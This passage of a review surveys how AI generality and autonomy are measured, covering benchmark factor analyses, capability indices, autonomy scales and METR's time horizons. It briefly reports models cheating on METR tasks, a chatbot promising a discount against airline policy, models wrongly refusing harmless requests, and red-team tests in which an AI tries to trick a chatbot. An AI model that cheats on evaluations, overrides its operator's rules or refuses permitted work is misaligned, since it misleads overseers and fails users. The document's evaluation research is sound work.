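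This evidence bears only indirectly on CHC. Personality tests rely on self-descriptions, which may be false, whereas in a memory test we can see directly whether a model produces the words on a list. But it is doubtful whether success on the list reflects a general ability that will show up in other tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats this as an open question for the CHC-based score. A century of testing people has made the procedures easy to repeat, but it hasn't shown that the adapted tasks measure the same property in machines.

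### The case for using people anyway

Hendrycks and colleagues defend their approach by calling humans "the only existing example of general intelligence". McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, had made a similar argument and added that a varied set of tests is better than a single challenge such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. A set of tests can detect small improvements that a single pass-or-fail challenge can't, and it can include tasks that the system's designers didn't foresee.

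This is a good reason to let human abilities determine how broad a test should be. But we can't tell from one example which features general intelligence requires and which are peculiar to the human brain. The two lists of ten differ in which features they include and how they divide them. Hendrycks and colleagues follow CHC in separating working memory, memory storage and memory retrieval, so memory makes up 30% of their score. DeepMind's researchers treat memory as a single faculty, because the division into short-term and long-term memory may not apply to machines. They also leave out speed, which depends partly on hardware, and recommend measuring it separately.

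Some evidence also suggests that the same tasks are hard for people and machines. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) cites research on simple tasks, such as addition and anagrams, in which the errors of people and AI systems were correlated once the researchers had a good measure of difficulty. If this holds more widely, we could learn something about machines from a difficulty scale based on people, even if machines' abilities have a different structure.

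Such a scale still depends on which people it uses. Comparisons with "human level" often rely on students or online workers because they are easy to recruit. Romero and colleagues want to use the whole world's population. If a fraction *p* of all people can solve a problem, its level is −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*), where *B* is a number they estimate separately for each ability. With *B* at 10, a problem that one person in a hundred can solve is at level 2. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they asked a language model to estimate the figures from the results of existing tests and descriptions of who took them. The best versions of this method had low errors when checked against real subgroups, but the human yardstick still depends partly on a language model's estimates of what people can do.

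Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the yardstick. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* considers the claim that AI had already reached AGI because it outperformed well-educated adults on many tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 could support this claim under a definition based on performance at selected tasks, but not under the CHC-based definition, which requires an educated adult's whole range of abilities, because the models had almost no long-term memory.

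The same paper rates how well each definition could settle public disputes about whether AGI has arrived. The CHC-based score does well on stating a clear test, covering many domains and specifying whom it compares machines with, but less well on saying whether AGI must act autonomously and on keeping its rules stable over time. A single author assigned these ratings and nobody has independently repeated them, so they are best read as a structured opinion. They also apply only to settling disputes. According to the paper, the criteria should be weighed differently for forecasting AI progress or triggering safety measures early.

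## Do benchmark scores reveal one general ability?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists inferred from this that human intelligence has a general factor, *g*. Researchers now look for the same pattern in AI models' benchmark scores. If one number per model accounts for most of the differences in their scores, it might serve as a general measure without anyone having to define intelligence first.

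### Finding a common factor in a table of scores

Suppose five models take three benchmarks, with these invented results:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Science | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 65% | 40% | −1.6 |
| Q | 30% | 60% | 30% | −2.0 |
| R | 40% | 70% | 60% | 0.4 |
| S | 50% | 80% | 50% | 1.2 |
| T | 60% | 75% | 70% | 2.0 |

The last column comes from *principal component analysis*. To calculate it, a researcher first puts the benchmarks on the same scale by subtracting each benchmark's average from its scores and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. Model P's maths score is 20 points below average and the standard deviation is about 14, so the score becomes −1.41. P's coding and science scores both become −0.71.

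The researcher then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The weights depend on the correlations, which here are 0.8 between maths and each of the other benchmarks and 0.7 between coding and science. They come to 0.59 for maths and 0.57 each for coding and science, which gives P a total of −1.6.

After rescaling, each benchmark has a variance of 1, so the total is 3. The first component has a variance of 2.53, or 84% of the total. If the benchmarks had been unrelated, no weighted sum could have explained more than a third of it. Factor analysis is similar but accounts only for variation the tests share, not variation peculiar to one test, so its percentages are not strictly comparable with these.

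The 84% depends on which benchmarks are included. Adding a fourth benchmark whose scores were unrelated to the other three would leave the models' first-component scores unchanged, but the component would then explain only 63% of the variance (2.53 out of 4). Adding several near-copies of the maths benchmark would make the component mostly a measure of maths.

The percentage also describes a group of models and doesn't measure how good any of them is. Subtracting 15 points from every score in the table would leave the last column unchanged, so a strong common factor is not evidence that a model is very general.

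### One factor or several

The early studies disagreed about how many factors there were. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors across 29 models and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one component explained most of the variation and three explained about 97%.

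Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, reduced 3,862 entries on a public leaderboard to 591 because many were slight variants of one another. Every pair of tests was positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and the general factor was also stronger than the human one. Besides a real difference between models and people, they suggested two possible reasons for the higher figures. Many of their tests had hundreds of questions, which reduces the effect of chance, and none tested spatial ability, so they covered a narrower range of abilities than a good human test does. They had expected four narrower factors matching the human model of abilities, but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

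The models in these studies are long out of date, but several later studies also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for major models released up to 2025. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) studied thousands of open models on a set of reasoning tasks.

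*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), by contrast, found that a single factor fitted eight safety benchmarks poorly and that three factors fitted much better. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to wrongly refuse more harmless ones, so a single score could not describe both behaviours.

| Study | Models | Tests | Explained by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
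| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance the tests share |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | 8 | 47% |

Most of the tests in the first five rows cover knowledge, reasoning, maths or coding, which developers try to improve together. Testing a wider range of tasks can also reveal more factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used 44 tasks and 60 models, and divided broad abilities such as language understanding into several narrower skills.

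One general factor and several narrower ones can coexist. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for the scores of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Their data came from the same leaderboard as Kearns's, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

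Krakauer subtracted the first component and looked for narrower factors in what was left. Competition maths and graduate-level science remained positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and coding. But seven of the ten correlations were negative and the average was −0.24, so Krakauer concluded that models trade one ability off against another. The average is weak evidence for that, because the subtraction would produce a similar average whatever the models were like. The first component was almost an equal average of the five scores, so the remainders add up to nearly zero, and their correlations must average about −0.25.

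### Size, age and shared training

If children aged 5 to 15 took tests in vocabulary, arithmetic and the long jump, their scores would be strongly correlated, because older children do better at all three. The first component would mostly measure age. Newer and larger AI models similarly tend to do better at most things.

Krakauer tested the effect of age by subtracting the improvement expected from each model's release date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the pattern remained. Among models released at about the same time, its share was 92% in the year to March 2024 and 77% over the next six months. The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to this second drop, but each period had only seven models. A later figure of 64% comes from only four models and a slightly different set of tests.

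A model's size is harder to separate from its ability. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts). Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Hardy and colleagues found that size had a strong and consistent effect on the general factor but little effect on several narrower factors.

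Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for size. When Kearns included size in the analysis, three factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But Kearns had also rescaled the scores to account for lucky guesses and the 100% limit. Rescaling alone produced almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split seems to come from the rescaling.

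Other results from the same thesis suggest that size is only part of the explanation. After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. When Kearns predicted models' scores on tasks left out of the analysis, predictions based on estimated abilities had about a third of the average squared error of those based on size alone.

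Shared training could explain some of what remains. Krakauer points out that companies train models on overlapping internet text and work to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. If a company improves its training data for maths, coding and science at the same time, all three scores will rise even if the improvements have nothing else in common.

None of this rules out a general ability. A larger model might do better at everything because it has more of one underlying ability, or because size improves many separate abilities at once. Either would produce the same correlations. Psychologists have debated a similar question about *g* since 1916, when Godfrey Thomson showed that tests drawing on overlapping sets of small mental processes could produce a general factor without any single ability behind it. For AI, researchers could help settle the question by training a model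 on one kind of task and seeing which other scores improve. Until it is settled, it is risky to assume the correlations will persist when developers change how they train models.

### Two ways to build a capability index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of results from a set of tests. It is easy to understand, but as with any weighted average, the choice of tests and weights can determine which model ranks first.

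Weighting the tests equally does not give them equal influence on the average. In the table of invented results, the maths scores range over 40 points and the coding scores over 20, so maths contributes more to the differences between the models' averages. Replacing a saturated test with a harder one lowers every model's average, so scores from different versions of an index are not directly comparable.

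The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together. It draws on *item response theory*, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The basic curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

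Suppose *a* is 1 for two benchmarks, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. A model that scores 73% on the easier benchmark has a capability of about 1. If it scores 27% on the harder benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty is about 2. A second model takes only the harder benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability equals that difficulty, and the curve predicts that it would score 88% on the easier one. A chain of overlapping tests can therefore put an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

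The method works well only if one number can describe each model. If a model is excellent at coding and poor at science, a single capability score will predict its results in both badly. The mix of benchmarks also matters, because a collection with many coding tests will produce a scale that mostly reflects coding. The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary, so a score twice as high doesn't mean a model is twice as capable.

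Small differences at the top of such rankings deserve little weight. Hardy and colleagues reranked the models on their leaderboard by the estimated general factor instead of the published average. The overall order was similar, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

### Whether a finite set of tests can stand for everything

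*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares general benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots, a room for tall things, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The paper argues that expanding a benchmark would not make it general, because any dataset is finite and reflects the choices of the people who made it.

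Their examples show how haphazard those choices can be. The creators of GLUE, a test of general language understanding, collected 30 suggestions from colleagues and rejected some because of licensing problems or awkward file formats. ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled pictures, was meant to cover the world of objects, but 45% of the pictures in its 2011 version came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

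Raji and colleagues also think that researchers have misused the *common task framework*, which grew out of work on speech recognition and translation in the 1980s. Competitors receive the same training data, attempt the same task and submit their programs to a referee for scoring. The framework was meant to judge systems by their measured performance on a well-defined practical job, rather than by how impressive the theory behind them was. Courts later accepted automated document search because of the TREC evaluations, which followed the same approach. When the task becomes "understanding language", referees can still score the programs, but there is no longer a practical job to check the results against.

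Averaging scores across tasks makes this worse, as the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff pointed out in a passage that Raji and colleagues quote. For identifying irises, 80% accuracy may be good enough, but a person deciding which mushrooms to eat might need 99%. Averaging the two results would not show whether a system is accurate enough for either task.

This is a strong objection to calling a benchmark a test of language understanding as a whole. It is a weaker objection to the search for a common factor, because a test does not have to include every task if results on some tasks predict results on others. Ruan and colleagues used simple benchmarks and weaker models to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. But researchers can check such predictions only on tasks that someone has already turned into a test, and those may differ in important ways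 from the rest.

A high benchmark score does not show that a system has a general ability. As Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues point out in *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024), a printed answer key would get 100% in an exam. They want developers to stop relying on general scores when deciding whether to deploy a system, and they propose a new profession, *model metrology*, whose members would build tests for particular uses. These tests should have clear limits set by experts in the field, generate new cases so that models cannot memorise the answers, and be easy for customers to run on their own systems.

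One example from Saxon and colleagues is a chatbot that promised an Air Canada customer a bereavement discount against the airline's policy. A Canadian court made the airline pay. The researchers doubt that general benchmarks could have predicted this failure. They suggest testing such a chatbot by having another AI play difficult customers, such as a stranded traveller or someone trying to trick the system into giving a discount, while a program checks each reply against the company's rules. IEEE's committee would consider this an effectiveness evaluation.

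### Keeping generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, agree that intelligence is too vague to measure and that no fixed list of tasks can represent it, but they still want to measure how broadly a system performs. They define generality as a system's expected average performance over a stated distribution of tasks, which specifies how often each kind of task comes up. This definition doesn't require assuming that a single ability produces the results.

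An average can hide large differences in breadth, so they also use a measure of generality that they credit to José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021). It arranges tasks by difficulty and records how often a system succeeds at each level. The two systems below have the same average:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| System Y | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

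X can do every easy task and no hard ones, so it is general but not very capable. Y fails half of the easiest tasks and passes half of the hardest, as a specialist might. The measure is meant to give X the higher score for generality because X's successes are all on easy tasks.

In the version that Dhar and colleagues give, generality is 1/*S*, where

*S*<sup>2</sup> = Σ (*h* − *h̄*)<sup>2</sup> × *ψ*(*h*)

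Here *h* is the level of difficulty, *ψ*(*h*) (psi) is the success rate at that level, and *h̄* is the average difficulty of the tasks the system passes. The paper uses an integral, but a sum works just as well with only four levels. X scores 1.41 and Y scores 0.63, as intended.

But a system that passed every task at all four levels would score only 0.45, because its successes are spread over a wider range. It would rank below Y, although it can do everything Y can. A measure of how abruptly success drops as tasks get harder would capture the idea better.

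Any such measure also depends on which tasks it covers. A chess program tested only on chess problems could have a curve as tidy as X's. To show that the program is narrow, the test would have to include other subjects, and someone would have to decide which ones and how to compare their difficulty with that of chess.

Dhar and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for testing on many tasks. If the tasks are independent random draws from the distribution, using more of them makes the estimate of average performance more accurate. This is correct, but their final formula also implies that a tester can make up for having few tasks by asking more questions about each. The formula leaves out an error term that appears earlier in their proof and depends only on the number of tasks. Asking more questions about each task doesn't reduce this error, because the answers reveal very little about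 performance on other tasks.

The assumption that tasks are drawn at random is also hard to satisfy, because benchmark designers usually choose tasks that are easy to collect and score. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, which would be an improvement, but a sample can be representative only of a particular population of tasks.

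## Can autonomy be put on a general scale?

IEEE's committee excluded measures of general autonomy and general intelligence from effectiveness evaluation. Autonomy is harder to discuss because people use the word for both what they let a system do (permitted autonomy) and what it can do without help (autonomous capability).

Recent definitions differ on which of these counts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without a user's involvement. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines it as the capacity to operate without external guidance. Requiring approval for every action reduces a model's autonomy under the first definition but not the second. Two people who agree on every fact about a set of agents could therefore rank their autonomy differently.

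### From undersea robots to self-driving cars

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces the later scales to this one. At level 1, the computer gives no help. At level 4, it suggests an action, and at level 5, it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, the operator has a limited time to veto the action, and at level 10, the computer decides everything and ignores the operator.

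This scale mostly measures how much autonomy a system is permitted, not how good its decisions are, so a program that steered a submarine at random without consulting anyone would be at level 10. Sheridan and other researchers later refined the scale by rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A sonar system might do all the gathering and analysis automatically but let the pilot choose the course.

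The best-known scale today is J3016, a standard for driving automation from the engineering society SAE International. It has six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At level 3, the driver may stop watching but must take over when the car signals them to. A level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody takes over.

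Levels 3 and 4 apply only within the car's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which its makers designed it to drive itself, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. Only level 5 has no such restriction. A shuttle that follows one private road and a taxi that covers a large city can both be at level 4, although the taxi has a far harder job. Below level 5, a car's level therefore means little without a description of its domain.

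SAE's scale also mixes capability with permission. Moving from level 3 to level 4 requires a car that can handle its own failures, and it also relieves the driver of the duty to take over. In cars the two usually change together, because makers design each feature around a particular role for the driver. But a company can change an AI agent's permissions without changing the agent.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology led an attempt to describe autonomy more fully, with a framework for unmanned vehicles and robots called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). It gives separate scores for mission complexity, environmental difficulty and the robot's independence from people. For example, a robot that mows a flat lawn unattended scores high on independence and low on the other two. A robot that searches a collapsed building with frequent help from an operator has the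 opposite pattern. Neither robot scores higher on all three, so calling one more autonomous overall requires weighting the scores.

In 2012, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. One reason was that a system can be at several levels at once. A drone might hold its course without help, suggest targets for its camera and need a person's permission to fire a weapon, and this division of work may change during the mission. The board also thought that levels drew too much attention to the computer and too little to how it works with its operator. It wanted designers to state which decisions the person and the computer would each make, and when.

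This is a good argument against giving a whole system one level, but a weaker one against rating each function separately in a stated situation, which is close to what the board recommended.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues propose a scale for AI agents with five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. They describe the same agent at different levels to show that autonomy does not have to follow from capability. The agent's model and tools stay the same, and so does the user's request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

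| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and helps with code. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the work, and the user can take over any part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, asking the user which topics to pursue. The user can comment or pause the work but cannot take it over. |
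| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and asks for approval only in specified situations, such as before a risky step. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can watch, and may be able to shut it down in an emergency. |

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy can be a "deliberate design decision". They distinguish it from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it may process thousands of sums unsupervised in the background. Another agent may have many tools and still stop regularly to ask for feedback.

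The example supports the conclusion well for lowering autonomy, because a developer can always make a capable agent ask for permission more often. Removing permission requests from a weak agent does raise its autonomy on this scale, but it will then make more mistakes that nobody catches.

The best level depends on what the user wants, so a higher level is not a better score. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for expert work in which mistakes are expensive or someone must be legally accountable. Level 2 suits people who want to learn, since a student who lets an agent translate everything gets no practice in the language.

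Users also choose how much autonomy to allow within the limits that developers set. In February 2026, Anthropic published data on Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong. A measure of permitted autonomy based on approvals would therefore rank experienced users higher than new users, while one based on interruptions might rank them lower.

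Some users do not know how much autonomy they have granted. Lassiter and Bent describe a study in which people misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Some hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go in carrying them out.

### Rating capability and permission separately

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil rate the two kinds of autonomy on separate scales. They compare an AI agent to an employee who can do a task alone but still needs a manager's approval.

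| Level | What the agent can do | What the company lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return results when called | Carry out a single task on command |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice, while people take the actions |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish tasks that people define | Carry out several steps under supervision |
| 4 | Work out how to reach a goal and finish open-ended work | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving each step |
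| 5 | Run a whole operation and adapt to changes | Make decisions under a general policy, without human intervention |

The company first rates the agent's capability, which sets the highest level it can be permitted. Reviewers then consider how much harm the agent could do, whether anyone could undo its actions and who would be accountable for them. They lower the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at level 1, the developers must redesign the application.

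The same agent can therefore have different permissions in different jobs. Zheng and colleagues point out that programmers can reverse an agent's changes to version-controlled code, but nobody can reverse its commands to an industrial chemical process. They applied the method to a data-engineering agent at their own company and deliberately gave it less autonomy than it was capable of using. They expect most agents to work at permission levels 1 to 3.

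The ceiling is the least convincing part of the method. It allows an agent at capability level 1 to act only when someone calls it, but a thermostat has even less ability to reason and can safely run a heating system unsupervised for years. Zheng and colleagues accept elsewhere that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly limited scope, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling. The capability an agent needs to work unsupervised depends on the job, so a general capability rating cannot determine it.

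### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, has produced the most influential measure of autonomous capability. It measures tasks by how long they take people. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the researchers calculate it:

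1. They pay skilled professionals to attempt each task and time them. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes 120, the task is 60 minutes long.
2. They run the AI model on each task six times, without human help, in a harness that gives it tools. A program scores the results, and reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated.
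3. They fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. They find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log<sub>2</sub>(*t*)

Here *t* is the length of the task in minutes and *p* is the model's chance of success. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A higher *α* means a more capable model, and *β* is how much the left side falls each time the task length doubles. When *p* is 50%, the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2<sup>*α*/*β*</sup> minutes.

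Suppose the best fit for model P has *α* = 6 and *β* = 1. Its time horizon is 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64 minutes, and the curve gives these success rates:

| Length of task | 4 minutes | 16 minutes | 64 minutes | 256 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P's chance of success | 98% | 88% | 50% | 12% |

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. P succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 24 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than three minutes. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons, because measuring those accurately would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

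The models' ranking can depend on which success rate is chosen. Suppose model Q has a 50% horizon of only 50 minutes but a steeper curve, with *β* = 2. Its 80% horizon is about 31 minutes, which is longer than P's. Someone who can check the work and discard failures might prefer P, and someone who needs reliable results might prefer Q.

Such reversals are probably uncommon among the models METR has tested. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compares two ways of fitting the curves, one with a separate steepness for each model and one with the same steepness for all. On 11 of 12 measures, the shared steepness gave better predictions of results on tasks left out of the fitting. If every curve is equally steep, the models have the same order at any success rate.

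A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to be how long an AI system can work by itself. METR notes that when AI agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in much less time. Solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times, not as doing one long task.

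### From an hour to 27 hours

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours less than a year later. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take that number literally. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all the tasks and too few were left to measure how much further its ability went. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks were unreliable.

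METR has since added harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Growth from one hour to 27 hours is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over the 20 months between the two reports. Progress may have sped up during that time, but the two figures also come from different sets of tasks, and changing the tasks can change the result considerably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an earlier revision that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thought the new tasks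 probably had a slightly different mix of difficulties, and said the exercise showed how important it is to define the range of tasks the horizon is supposed to describe.

The human times are also uncertain. When METR made that revision, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks at least eight hours long, and it relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people typically differ. It also found that accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

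The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. This is expected because an error that doubles the length of every task doubles every model's horizon and leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that affects only the long tasks would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had introduced such an error by giving its hardest tasks to its strongest people.

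### What a longer horizon means

Equal increases in the time horizon may not be equal increases in ability. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 26 AI models to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then compared those estimates with how long the tasks took people. Difficulty generally rose with length, but tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were all about equally hard. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon across most of that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

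Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good guide to which models are more capable, and roughly by how much, even where the minutes are misleading. But the minutes make the measure easy to understand. Without them, it is an index in arbitrary units, like the Epoch Capabilities Index.

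A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across the models. When a model repeated a task, all its attempts had the same outcome 83% of the time, whereas the fitted curves implied about 60%. Length leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a particular model, so a company whose work resembles the tasks a model always fails would gain nothing from the model's average success rate.

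METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. For some kinds of work, a time horizon may not make sense at all. If longer tasks are not harder for AI, no particular length separates the tasks a model can do from those it cannot. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that in tests of video understanding, the time people needed was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed. Other researchers found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

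The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR times people who are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might be much faster. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

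METR's November update therefore included some work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. It also reports that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are hard to convert into hours because there is no automatic check for success and experts may disagree about what a good answer is.

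A horizon measured on one company's own work can be much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives data on its researchers' use of AI agents. The agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). That implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most for this work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on the Epoch index. At 80% success, they were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's internal work. The exact ratio depends on that conversion, but METR's own warnings give reason to expect a gap in this direction.

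METR's test also gives no credit for asking the right question. A model that needs one fact from its user to finish a task fails, just like a model that misunderstands the whole task. Feng and colleagues want evaluators to let users work with an agent during a test, which would show how much help it needs and whether it asks when it should. The result would depend on who the users were, as it does when people use an agent at work.

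### Whether one number can hold autonomy

Liu and colleagues combine autonomy with other features of an agent to classify its risk as low, medium or high. They score twelve features from 1 to 3, including how closely people supervise the agent, how many systems it can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions. A 3 on any feature makes the agent high-risk, and so does level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

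Under Liu and colleagues' rule, an agent's highest score determines its risk level. An unsupervised calculator agent that scores 3 for autonomy and 1 for everything else would be high-risk, while an agent that scores 2 for everything would be only medium-risk, even though their averages are about 1.2 and 2.0. The researchers chose the rule so that an average could not hide one serious danger. They also say that the average helps to separate low risk from medium, but the rule makes it redundant, because an agent is low-risk only if every score is 1 and a single 2 makes it medium-risk. The rule is a cautious way to decide which agents need close review, but it does not rank them by autonomy.

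Information theory offers a way to define autonomy without a list of features. In a version developed by Nils Bertschinger and colleagues in 2008, a system is autonomous to the extent that its present state helps predict its next state, even for someone who already knows the state of its environment. A light that blinks on and off regardless of its surroundings can score one bit, because an observer who knows whether it is on now can predict exactly what it will do next. A simple thermostat whose state depends only on the room temperature scores zero. This is a precise measure of independence from the environment, but the blinking light is no better than the thermostat at getting anything done without help.

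A single number can describe autonomous capability reasonably well for a stated range of tasks if success is checkable and tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's time horizon does this for much of software engineering. One can also measure permitted autonomy by recording which actions need approval, who can stop the system and how often they do. But those records describe a deployment and change when the owner changes a setting, so they cannot be a general measure of the system itself.

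Combining capability and permission in one score would hide the difference between them, which often matters most. On Zheng and colleagues' scales, an agent with capability 2 and permission 4 averages 3, and so does an agent with capability 4 and permission 2. The first agent is likely to make mistakes that nobody catches. The second will do little harm while its restrictions hold, but it is closer to what worried IEEE's committee, because it could do much more than its owners intend if those restrictions failed.

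## Do general measures predict effectiveness at a particular job?

If systems with high general scores usually do a particular job better, the score is evidence of effectiveness at that job, even though it measures something else. A buyer could use it as people use a barometer, which measures air pressure, to decide whether to take an umbrella.

Psychologists use the term *predictive validity* for the degree to which test scores predict a later result that people care about. They usually express it as a correlation, where 0 means the scores don't help predict the result and 1 means they predict it perfectly. As with other kinds of validity, researchers have to establish it separately for each use, so they have to compare general scores with performance at real jobs.

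### What an employer can infer from a test score

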